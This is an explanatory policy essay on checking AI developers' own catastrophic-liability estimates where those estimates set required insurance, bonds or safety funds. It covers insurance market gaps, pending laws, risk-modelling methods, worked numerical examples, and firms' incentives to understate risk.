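# Verifying AI developers' own estimates of catastrophic liability when those estimates set required insurance or safety funds

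## Why a developer's own estimate would decide how much money it must hold

An AI developer's catastrophic liability is the money it would owe to other people if one of its systems caused a disaster, such as a cyberattack that shut down a power grid or an epidemic that began with a pathogen someone designed with a model's help. This could exceed everything the developer owns. A government could require the developer to secure money in advance through insurance, a bond or a fund, so that victims could still be compensated. That amount is the developer's required security. An obvious starting point for setting it is the developer's own liability estimate, which is its figure for the damages it might owe third parties and the probabilities behind that figure.

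The developer knows more about its systems than anyone else does, but the higher its estimate, the more money it has to tie up. A regulator who relies on the estimate therefore needs some way to check it.

### Firms that cannot pay what they owe

Liability law compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive, but it can do neither if the defendant has no money. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in a 1986 article. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes, and liability above its assets does not deter it.

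As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm, meaning probability times loss, is $1 billion a year. But the developer can't pay more than the $10 billion it has, so its own expected bill is only $100 million a year. Now suppose a safety measure would cost $300 million a year and halve the chance of disaster. It would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year, so it is worth buying. However, it would save the developer only $50 million a year, and a developer that considered only its legal bills would turn it down.

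More generally, let *x* be what the firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of disaster at that level of care, *H* the harm and *A* the firm's assets. Society does best when *x + p(x)·H* is as small as possible. The firm minimises *x + p(x)·min(A, H)*. Whenever *A* is smaller than *H*, the firm stops spending too early, and it stops earlier the bigger the harm is relative to the assets. (This is a model of one incentive. Developers may also care about their reputation, or about not causing disasters, and nothing in the formula captures that.)

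The same arithmetic explains why a firm in this position buys little insurance voluntarily. It would pay a fair premium of $1 billion a year for full cover, to remove an expected bill of only $100 million. This is the case for making financial security compulsory. If an insurer has to cover the whole $100 billion and charges according to the risk, the safety measure cuts the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, and the developer gains by paying for it. This only works if the insurer can see that the measure is in place and knows roughly how much it reduces the risk. Otherwise the premium stays at $1 billion and the developer still has a reason to skip the measure.

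### The forms security can take

With liability insurance, an insurer collects a premium, pays claims up to a limit, and bears the loss. With a surety bond, a third party (the surety) promises to pay up to a stated sum if the developer does not meet its obligation, and can then try to get its money back from the developer. A letter of credit works much the same way, except that a bank makes the promise and pays when someone presents the documents the letter specifies.

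The remaining forms depend on the developer's own money. A safety fund is money the developer sets aside in advance, usually in trust, to pay for harm or for preventing it. Self-bonding means the developer meets the requirement with its own promise to pay, without outside collateral. A captive insurer is an insurance company the developer owns. It issues policies like any other insurer, but unless it buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers) from an outside company, the developer and its captive are only insuring themselves.

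The form of financial assurance a rule allows greatly affects how much an estimate can be trusted. An outside insurer can lose its own money if it accepts too low an estimate, so it has a reason to check the figure carefully first. A surety or bank has less reason to, because it loses money only if the developer cannot reimburse it, although a catastrophe is the kind of event that could leave the developer unable to do so. With self-bonding or a pure captive, nobody outside the firm has money at risk if the estimate is too low.

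### Who picks the number

A legislature could avoid relying on developers' estimates by writing one sum into the statute. This would be simple to administer, but a developer whose model can help build weapons would have to hold the same amount as one whose model cannot. A regulator could instead produce its own figure for each firm, but it would have to rely largely on information the developer holds: test results on unreleased models, records of near misses, and data on how customers use the system and how often the safeguards fail.

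Even insurers struggle to assess AI risks from the outside. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies this information gap as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run or for what purposes, and cannot tell whether customers have the risk controls they claim. The problem may be getting worse for the most advanced models. Anthropic gave only a vetted group of partners access to its Mythos model, which led the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re to ask how an insurer can price a model that outsiders cannot examine, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026).

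So the estimate will depend on the developer's knowledge even if somebody else signs it. The developer also has a motive for shading, which means reporting a lower probability or loss than it believes in order to reduce the required security. Suppose the invented firm's security costs 2% of its face value each year, and the rule sets that face value equal to the firm's own figure for the worst loss. Reporting $40 billion instead of $100 billion saves the firm $1.2 billion a year. A regulator may find strong proof that the figure was too low only after the catastrophe, when the damages have already taken all the firm's assets and a fine would add nothing. The firm's inability to pay, which justifies the rule, also weakens the threat of punishment for misreporting, so a useful check must work before the disaster. The rule would also give an advantage to whichever competitor shaded most.

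### How much cover the market sells

A developer's own estimate matters more because, in late 2026, developers cannot buy the cover they need from insurers who assess the risk themselves. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story by Jean Eaglesham in Hindustan Times. CSIS puts the top limits on specialist AI products at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI had secured about $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks by late 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times, though Semafor notes that accounts of the figure conflicted and treats $300 million as the upper end.

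New York's new AI law counts property damage as catastrophic once it passes $1 billion. That threshold is twenty times the Munich Re limit and more than three times OpenAI's reported cover.

The biggest AI developers seem to want more insurance than they can find. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that they are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that for such liabilities "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers who specialise in AI put the developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. Both claims come from people who sell AI insurance and gain from talk of a gap, and the liability estimate includes copyright suits and claims over chatbot harm as well as catastrophes. The policy limits are stronger evidence of a gap.

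Anthropic gives a similar warning in the registration statement for its planned share sale. After a catastrophic AI incident, it says, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the exposure, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In a passage reproduced by the National Law Review, Anthropic also calls the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to get some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all. These warnings are limited evidence, because companies fill such filings with them partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and an expert on share offerings told CBS News that a sprawling list of risks is common. Still, the warning about the industry's capacity is consistent with the coverage limits that insurers offer.

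Meanwhile, insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk insurers now carry is "silent", meaning that it falls under general business policies whose wording neither covers AI nor excludes it. In 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms that much of the industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and state insurance commissioners approved over 80% of the requests. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions on file for general liability policies in 49 states by the middle of the year.

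Those counts measure what insurers are allowed to do, but the same article describes the actual rollout of AI exclusions as limited so far. The American insurer AIG, for example, says it adopts the standard forms automatically. Most of these policies also belong to businesses that use AI, not to the few firms that build the largest models. But if those businesses lose their cover, someone harmed through one of them has more reason to seek compensation from the developer, which increases the developer's own exposure.

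The insurance market might grow into this role, though cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes many start-ups entering the gaps that cautious insurers leave. But a single faulty model can cause losses at thousands of companies at once, so insurers can't rely on their usual method of pooling many unrelated risks. Better information would not solve this problem, because an insurer could fully believe a developer's estimate and still lack the capital to back it.

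For now, developers' own money fills the gap. OpenAI was weighing a form of self-insurance out of its investors' funds in 2025, and Anthropic has drawn on internal resources to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, enough to pay for many disasters, and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times as much. A firm may spend the cash in its general account, or promise it to others, before victims come to claim it, so holding that cash does not guarantee that they will be paid.

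A rule that demanded tens of billions of dollars of security today would thus push developers towards safety funds, self-bonding and captive insurers, where no outsider stands to lose money if the estimate is wrong. The accuracy of the developer's own figure matters so much mainly because, for some years at least, there may be no market price to correct it.

### What the law requires so far

No AI law in force appears to base the amount of financial security a developer must hold on the developer's own estimate of its liability. The recent measures that deal most directly with catastrophic harm from AI do not require financial security at all.

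New York's Assembly bill 9449 rewrites the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's insurers, will administer the law. Developers pay a share of the office's running costs and face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. None of this money is for victims, and the law creates no private right to sue.

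The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published a summary of its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would impose strict liability, so that victims would not need to prove negligence or a defect, for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do $1 billion or more in property damage. The provisions listed in the summary include no duty to hold insurance, a bond or a fund. Shavell's analysis applies fully to such a bill, because strict liability makes it easier to win a judgment against the developer but does nothing to ensure that the developer can pay.

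Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, contains no duty to hold security either, but it comes close to calling for an estimate. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both counted over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level by weighing a model's expected benefits against its risks, with regard to "the probability and magnitude" of both. Someone would therefore have to form a view on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, but no sum of money would depend on that view.

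In the meantime, the bill would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how developers assess that risk, or incident reporting. The ban does not mention a duty to hold insurance or a fund, so on a plain reading a state could still impose one. But if the state based the fund's size on the developer's estimate, it would have trouble checking that estimate, because requiring the developer to disclose its workings or submit them to an outside auditor would probably violate the ban.

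## How a liability estimate is built and turned into a required sum

To estimate its liability, a developer lists the ways its AI could cause a catastrophe, gives each one a yearly probability, estimates the harm, converts deaths and damage into money, and works out what share it would owe. These figures form a loss distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total liability for the year, including zero. The regulator's rule then turns the distribution into a single required sum.

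AI developers have little established practice to draw on when estimating their liability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries. Published models also tend to estimate the harm to society but not who pays for it.

### Scenarios and their probabilities

Nobody can list every way an AI system might cause a disaster, so assessors need a systematic way to search. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers one, based on a method nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong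 as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They also work backwards from disasters, such as the failure of a power grid, to the events that would have to come first.

The next step is to break each scenario into stages and estimate them separately:

*P(disaster) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)*

In an invented example, a developer estimates a 20% chance that a serious group will try to attack a power grid with its model's help this year. It gives such a group a 10% chance of getting past the model's safeguards and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives a 0.2% chance of catastrophe this year, or one in 500.

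The evidence for these numbers varies a lot in quality. Capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous tasks, help with the last one. The developer can test the safeguards by hiring people to attack them. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of testers who bypass a safety filter 30% of the time, which they would count as only partial evidence because the result depends on the test conditions. Past incidents and near misses also help, although most are much smaller than a catastrophe. Estimating the chance that a serious group makes an attempt is mostly a matter of judgment.

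The scale of deployment matters most for accidents, where the system itself does something harmful. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action as *1 − (1 − h)^T*, where *h* is the chance at each step and *T* is the number of steps. If a system takes a harmful action once in a billion steps on average and runs for 100 million steps a year, the yearly chance is about 10%. With ten times as many steps, the chance is 63%. A developer knows its usage well, but it can't easily measure a failure rate of one in a billion.

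Because of this uncertainty, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose a band, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", which avoids the false precision of a figure like 0.2%. But a rule that sets a required sum needs a single figure, and the grid attack would add ten times as much to expected loss at the top of that band as at the bottom.

### From harm to money owed

Some harms are already measured in dollars, but deaths have to be converted. The severity table in Wisakanto and colleagues' framework puts 20 deaths on the same level as $200 million of damage and 700 deaths on the same level as $7 billion, or $10 million per death. However, it puts 40,000 deaths on the same level as $40 billion, or $1 million per death. A developer that used the table to price a disaster of that size would get a tenth of the figure that $10 million per death gives. Courts don't use a standard price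 per life, so estimating what a developer would owe also requires predicting what they would award.

The harm also depends on how much of the damage people can undo, and a developer can underestimate it by multiplying averages. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that a capable attacker may delete logs and move faster than the people repairing the damage. Recovery is therefore worst in the biggest attacks. Suppose half of all attacks threaten $10 billion, of which victims recover 80%, and half threaten $90 billion, of which they recover 20%. Multiplying the average threat of $50 billion by the average unrecovered share of 50% gives an average loss of $25 billion. The actual losses are $2 billion and $72 billion, which average $37 billion.

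Suppose the grid attack would kill 2,000 people and do $40 billion of damage. At $10 million a death, the total harm is $60 billion. The developer might not owe all of it, because the grid operator may have left its systems exposed or the attackers may have been able to succeed without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates harm that would happen anyway from the additional harm AI makes possible, but a court might not divide the damages that way. If the developer expects to owe half, its loss is $30 billion.

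Victims also have to prove which system was involved. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a way to price insurance for autonomous AI agents. It reduces the expected loss by an "attribution discount" when the records of what an agent did are hard to verify. A developer could apply a similar discount to its own liability. This would be reasonable as a forecast of what courts will make it pay, but the developer could then lower its estimate by keeping worse records, without making anybody safer.

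The law could simplify this step. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that developers carry strict, exclusive liability for AI catastrophes up to a cap, on the model of nuclear power. Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer, which would owe everything up to the cap and so would not need to estimate its share. The probabilities would still be just as hard to estimate. Trout expects that there will be too little claims history to price such rare events, and that insurers will need models of how the disasters happen.

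*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) shows how test results can be used to estimate liability. Its illustrative calculation combines a model's failure rate on a benchmark with how often the relevant situation arises, how often enforcement follows, roughly 3 million queries a year, and the damages that statutes provide for. By design, the calculation uses a typical award and leaves out rare, catastrophic ones. That makes sense for everyday harms, but an estimate used in a rule on catastrophic liability needs to include those rare awards.

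### What researchers found when they filled in the numbers

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks for the non-profit SaferAI. The attacks range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates the expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

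They first estimated these factors for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI, using crime data, case studies and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, estimated these changes for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The experts gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, discussed their disagreements, and then answered again. Because this process takes experts weeks or months, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other eight scenarios.

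A simulation combined the answers by picking one expert, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. With the AI available in late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, ransomware against large firms and state espionage. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder attackers, and partly because they gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than those in the original data. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers the average, even if the central guess stays the same.

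Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so their figures can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were as much as 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, since moderate disagreements compound when a model multiplies estimates together. A developer that could choose its own estimators might therefore get a far lower figure without anyone lying.

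Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A developer would also have to change their models to estimate liability with them, because the models cover the harm from all attackers worldwide, not the share that one company would owe. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. As safeguards improve, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the whole result by a factor that accounts for them. A developer that claimed its safeguards stop 90% of attackers would then cut its estimate by 90%.

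A subtler problem is that the simulation produces a range of opinions about the *average* yearly harm, but a rule based on rare losses needs the range of harm that could happen in a single year. If every expert agreed that the average was $200 million, the simulation would show no spread, even if the harm were zero in most years and $1 trillion in a very bad one. The team recognises that its method handles extreme losses poorly and suggests modelling them separately.

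### Two ways to turn the distribution into a sum

Suppose a developer ends up with three scenarios, at most one of which can happen in any year. A is a large computer outage, B is the grid attack described above, and C is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, for which the developer is fully liable at $10 million a death.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss to the developer | Probability × loss | Chance of a larger loss |
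|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $2 billion | $40 million | 0.21% |
| B | 0.2% | $30 billion | $60 million | 0.01% |
| C | 0.01% | $1,000 billion | $100 million | 0% |

The expected loss is the sum of the fourth column, $200 million a year. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed system for monitoring AI risk continuously, also defines risk as expected harm over a set period, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends expected harm as the basis for limits on misuse risk. The expected loss is the natural starting point for an insurance premium, but a poor guide to how much money a developer should have available. A fund of $200 million would cover only a tenth of the cost of A, the smallest disaster on the list, and a developer that added $200 million every year would need 150 years to save enough for B.

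A percentile rule deals with this by setting the required security at the loss that the developer has no more than a stated chance of exceeding in a year. The "maximum probable loss" that US regulators use for rocket launches is a rule of this type. Under a 99.9th-percentile rule, the stated chance is 0.1%. Security of $2 billion would not be enough, because the chance of a larger loss is 0.21%. The chance of a loss above $30 billion is only 0.01%, so the developer must hold $30 billion.

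Suppose the developer improves its safeguards and cuts the probability of B to a third of its earlier value, or about 0.067%. The expected loss falls by a fifth, to $160 million. But the chance of losing more than $2 billion is now about 0.077%, which is below the limit, so the required security drops from $30 billion to $2 billion. If the grid attack still happens, the security will cover only a fifteenth of what the developer owes.

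With more scenarios between $2 billion and $30 billion, the drop would be less sudden. But detailed scenarios are expensive to produce, so a real estimate may well rest on a short list with similar gaps.

### How a developer could lower each figure

Under the percentile rule, a developer gains most by slightly understating a probability that is close to the cutoff. In the grid example, the developer could report 14%, 7% and 7% for the three stages instead of 20%, 10% and 10%. Each change is small enough to pass as an honest difference of opinion, but together they reduce B to about 0.069%, low enough to cut the required security to $2 billion.

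Developers can also lower the required sum at the legal step. The $30 billion for B assumed that the developer would owe half of the $60 billion harm. If the developer instead has a 50% chance of owing everything and a 50% chance of owing nothing, the expected loss is the same, but the percentile rule requires $60 billion. If its lawyers then lower the estimated chance of losing in court from 50% to 40%, the required security falls by $58 billion, to $2 billion.

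If the rule instead required developers to cover the largest single scenario with a probability above 0.1%, a developer could split the grid attack into three regional versions, each with a probability of 0.067%, and none of them would count. Adding up the probabilities of all the larger losses, as in the table, prevents this.

The percentile rule leaves out C. The epidemic could become nine times more likely, or kill ten times as many people, and the developer would still have to hold only $30 billion. The rule therefore gives the developer no financial reason to study C carefully or to prevent it.

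An expected-loss rule has the opposite weakness, because C provides half of the total and the developer therefore gains most by understating it. If the developer reports a probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the expected loss falls from $200 million to $110 million. If the true probability is one in 1,000, the expected loss should be $1.1 billion. A few years without such an event won't show which probability is right. The developer could also omit C, arguing that the evidence is too weak to support any number.

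That excuse would have some basis, because *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found the evidence on biological risks too limited to support even a quantitative minimum for a safety threshold. So in this example, the scenario that adds most to the expected loss comes from a field with some of the weakest evidence.

This is a general feature of heavy-tailed losses, where very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. From B to C, the loss grows 33-fold while the probability falls only 20-fold, so C adds more to the expected loss than B. If this pattern continued, a still larger and rarer scenario D would add even more, and the total would depend on where the developer stopped its list. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if developers and their customers make little effort to control the largest risks. It finds that incidents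 per unit of use seem to be falling, while the largest possible loss from a single incident seems to be growing. A developer could cite the first trend as evidence of safety even while its expected loss was rising.

A regulator could instead require security equal to the average loss across the worst 0.1% of outcomes. In the example, this is $127 billion. Cutting B to a third would lower it only to about $120 billion, so there is no sudden drop to exploit. But reporting C as ten times less likely would lower it to about $40 billion, so this rule too depends heavily on C's probability, which nobody knows.

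Capping liability would reduce the problem. Trout argues that a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would probably make developers scale back their activities rather than take more care. With a cap of $200 billion, C would contribute $20 million to an expected loss of $120 million, or a sixth instead of half. If C happened, victims would still bear the other $800 billion. Alternatively, the regulator could set the probability of C, using the same figure for every model with similar capabilities, and let developers estimate only A and B. The regulator's figure might be no more accurate than the developers' own, but no developer could save money by understating the probability. However, a developer that did make C less likely would get no credit unless the regulator's figure took its safeguards into account.

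## Why the developer's figure may be too low

A developer may report less risk than it believes exists (shading), sincerely believe a number that is too low (error), or leave a possible disaster out of its estimate (omission). These problems need different remedies. Punishment can deter shading, but it doesn't correct honest errors. Averaging several developers' estimates cancels some honest errors, but the average will still be too low if they all shade. Neither remedy accounts for a disaster that nobody has thought of.

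### What shading is worth

In the example with three scenarios, reporting the grid attack as about a third as likely as the developer believes cuts the required security from $30 billion to $2 billion. Suppose security costs 5% of its face value each year, because a bank charges for its promise or because money in a trust can't buy chips. The lower report then saves 5% of $28 billion, or $1.4 billion a year. (At the 2% assumed earlier, it saves $560 million.)

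That saving is seven times the expected loss from all three scenarios, so the developer's costs depend more on what it reports than on the harm it is likely to cause. Real safeguards that cut the chance of the attack to a third would save the same $1.4 billion. They would be well worth buying at $300 million a year, but changing a few percentages in a report costs almost nothing, and an auditor who depends on the developer for fees may not object to the change.

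If the regulator catches one in ten understated reports, the fine would have to exceed $14 billion to outweigh the developer's gain from understating its liability. That is thousands of times the maximum fine in New York's AI law.

Competition also gives developers a reason to estimate low. Friedman argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) that a developer that shifts money and computing power from building better models to safety may lose ground to rivals that don't. A developer that has to lock up money as security faces the same disadvantage.

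### The loss a firm with limited assets faces

Because a developer can't lose more than it has, its own expected loss for each scenario is *p × min(L, A)*, where *p* is the yearly probability, *L* is what it would owe and *A* is what it can pay. With $20 billion of payable assets, the figures are:

| Scenario | Expected loss to society, *p × L* | Developer's own expected loss, *p × min(L, A)* |
|---|---|---|
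| A (computer outage) | $40 million | $40 million |
| B (grid attack) | $60 million | $40 million |
| C (epidemic) | $100 million | $2 million |
| Total | $200 million | $82 million |

The epidemic makes up half of society's expected loss but only about a fortieth of the developer's. If it became ten times as likely, society's expected loss would rise by $900 million a year and the developer's by $18 million. A $50 million study that might reveal such a change is therefore a poor investment for the developer. Limited assets thus discourage developers from studying their risks, as well as encouraging them to understate their estimates.

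The size of this effect depends on the firm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion in damages. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay that much themselves, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that many start-ups plausibly could not. He used 2025 finances, and Anthropic, which he counted among the doubtful cases, reportedly had $131 billion on hand in 2026. He concludes that competition and psychology distort developers' decisions more than limited assets do.

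But $20 billion is a limit on insurance, and the harm could be far larger. Friedman's benchmarks are Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. In the example, even a developer with $300 billion in assets available to pay claims would have an expected loss of $130 million instead of $200 million, and the epidemic would account for the entire difference.

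The formula also leaves out the future profits that owners lose when their firm goes bankrupt. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the prospect of losing these profits can make a firm more careful than is efficient, if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival. If poor profits are the main threat, the firm takes even less care than its limited assets would lead one to expect. Trout thinks AI start-ups mostly fear falling behind.

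Suppose the owners of the $20 billion developer expect future profits worth $300 billion, and would lose them in any disaster the firm couldn't pay for. Their expected loss from the grid attack is then $640 million a year, over three times society's expected loss from all three scenarios. This gives them a strong reason to prevent the attack, but a weaker one to report its true probability. Holding $30 billion of security would let the firm survive the attack, which is worth about $580 million a year to them, but it would cost $1.4 billion a year more than holding $2 billion.

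### Honest mistakes

People can know the average risk of an activity and still believe that their own risk is lower. They also tend either to treat very small probabilities as zero or to give them far too much weight. According to Trout, research on managers finds similar biases inside firms, although older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to manage rare risks better. He argues that AI developers are especially prone to these biases because the industry is young and start-up founders are known for optimism. This is plausible, but it is an inference from other industries, and Trout works for a company that insures AI.

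Competition makes such errors more harmful through the winner's curse. In an auction for an oil field, the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the field's value the most, even if the bids are right on average. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn that the AI companies keenest to build and release models may similarly be those that judge their models the safest, "however irrationally", even if other companies' models are safer.

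For instance, five developers might have equally risky models, each with a true 0.2% chance a year of causing a grid attack. Their honest estimates are 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.35%, which average to the true figure. The developer at 0.05% sees the least reason to wait, so it releases first. The percentile rule also requires it to hold only $2 billion, compared with $30 billion for each of the others, which leaves it an extra $1.4 billion a year to spend on growth. Its model could become the most widely used, with an estimated risk that is a quarter of the true figure.

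Trout argued in 2024 that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. The argument is theoretical, and no one has measured how strong the effect is. Developers would soon learn from experience if they had misjudged a frequent harm, but not if they had misjudged one expected once in 500 years. A regulator with all five developers' estimates would notice if one was far below the rest, but not if all five shared an error, such as too much faith in the same safety test.

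Managers are also likely to leave before a low estimate can be proved wrong. Trout cites John Downer, who writes about catastrophic technologies and argues that managers hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. A manager who stays for four years has a 99.2% chance of leaving before the grid attack happens. Over the same period, the lower estimate saves $5.6 billion. The figure can stay low without the manager falsifying anything if nobody commissions the study that would raise it.

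### What the estimate leaves out

A scenario that isn't on the list counts as a loss of zero, so leaving one out can only lower the expected loss, whereas an error in a probability can raise or lower it. Suppose the developer has overlooked a disaster that is half as likely as the grid attack and would cost it $80 billion. Adding it would raise the expected loss from $200 million to $280 million. It would also raise the chance of losing more than $30 billion to 0.11%, just above the limit, so the required security would jump to $80 billion.

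Outsiders may have the same gaps. Trout concludes from case studies of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism that insurers can generally price risks they have identified but struggle with those they haven't. He doubts that any other institution does better. He therefore sees great value in exercises to identify new risks before anyone tries to quantify them.

Even a developer that lists every possible failure can miss the connections between them. Suppose 1,000 companies use its model, and each has a 1% chance a year of suffering a $100 million loss because of it. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail in an average year, and a rule that sets security at the 99.9th percentile of annual losses requires about $2 billion. If the 1% is instead the chance that a single flaw causes losses at all 1,000 companies at once, the expected loss is still $1 billion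 a year, but the required security is $100 billion. Data on individual failures from ordinary years could look reassuring in both cases.

Fear of lawsuits can also lead developers to leave risks out of the estimate. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts usually reject claims for unforeseeable harm. A signed document giving the grid attack a 0.2% chance would help the victim on both points. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers may therefore avoid investigating or documenting risks. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own systems.

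Plaintiffs already look for evidence of this kind. In a suit Ramakrishnan describes, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over objections from some of its safety researchers. No court has yet decided whether that is true, but a company lawyer could easily conclude that keeping written objections is risky. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information, which reduced firms' liability but increased the risk of harm.

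Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, and could treat this work as evidence that a developer was not negligent. They also suggest strict liability for some kinds of risk. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate properly. A duty to file an estimate would at least force developers to write something down. But a high figure would increase the security a developer had to provide and, unless the law limited how plaintiffs could use the figure, would also cost the developer money in court.

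### Reasons to report too high a figure

The risk of lawsuits can also push the figure up. If a developer filed a low estimate while its own tests pointed to a higher one, victims could accuse it of concealment, so its lawyers might prefer a number that nobody could later call too low. A high figure might help the developer look responsible to customers, regulators and the researchers it wants to hire. Even an honest estimate can be too high, because some people give tiny probabilities too much weight.

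A large developer might also overstate its estimate to create a requirement that smaller rivals can't afford. Security of $30 billion would cost $1.5 billion a year at 5%. The Canadian start-up Cohere had annualised revenue of about $100 million in May 2025, by Trout's account, which would not have covered even a tenth of that cost. But overstatement hurts rivals only if it raises their requirements too. If each developer's estimate sets only its own security, a high figure makes that developer less competitive. The danger is greater if the regulator uses the largest firms' reports to set a common probability for the whole industry.

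Some AI executives already state very high probabilities of disaster. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, the median estimate for an extinction-level event was 5%. People who give such estimates might seem unlikely to report too little risk.

Probabilities of catastrophe stated in interviews aren't liability estimates. They aren't annual, they cover the whole industry, and they don't show what any one company would owe. If everyone died, no one would be left to bring or hear a claim. Stating such a probability in an interview also costs a company far less money than putting it in a filing that determines how much security the company must post. And people who worry about a risk may still take it. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, saying that fear of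 making "Terminator real" had slowed him, but that it was now "pedal to the metal".

A regulator could still use public statements to check whether a filing is plausible. Suppose a chief executive gives a 10% chance that AI developers together cause a catastrophe over 20 years. That is about 0.5% a year if spread evenly, or 0.1% for a company responsible for a fifth of the risk. If the company's filing put the chance of its worst scenario at 0.01% a year, the company should have to explain the difference. It might reasonably say that the executive meant extinction, for which no court could award compensation. But someone who thinks extinction is that likely would normally consider smaller disasters a serious risk too.

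### When to expect a low figure

A low figure is most likely when a developer's estimate sets only its own requirement, security is expensive, and nobody outside the firm loses money if the estimate is wrong. The developer's reasons to overstate would then have to outweigh the savings from a low estimate, which could exceed a billion dollars a year. A good reputation might be worth that much to some firms, but most customers probably would not notice whether the figure in a filing was 0.2% or 0.07%.

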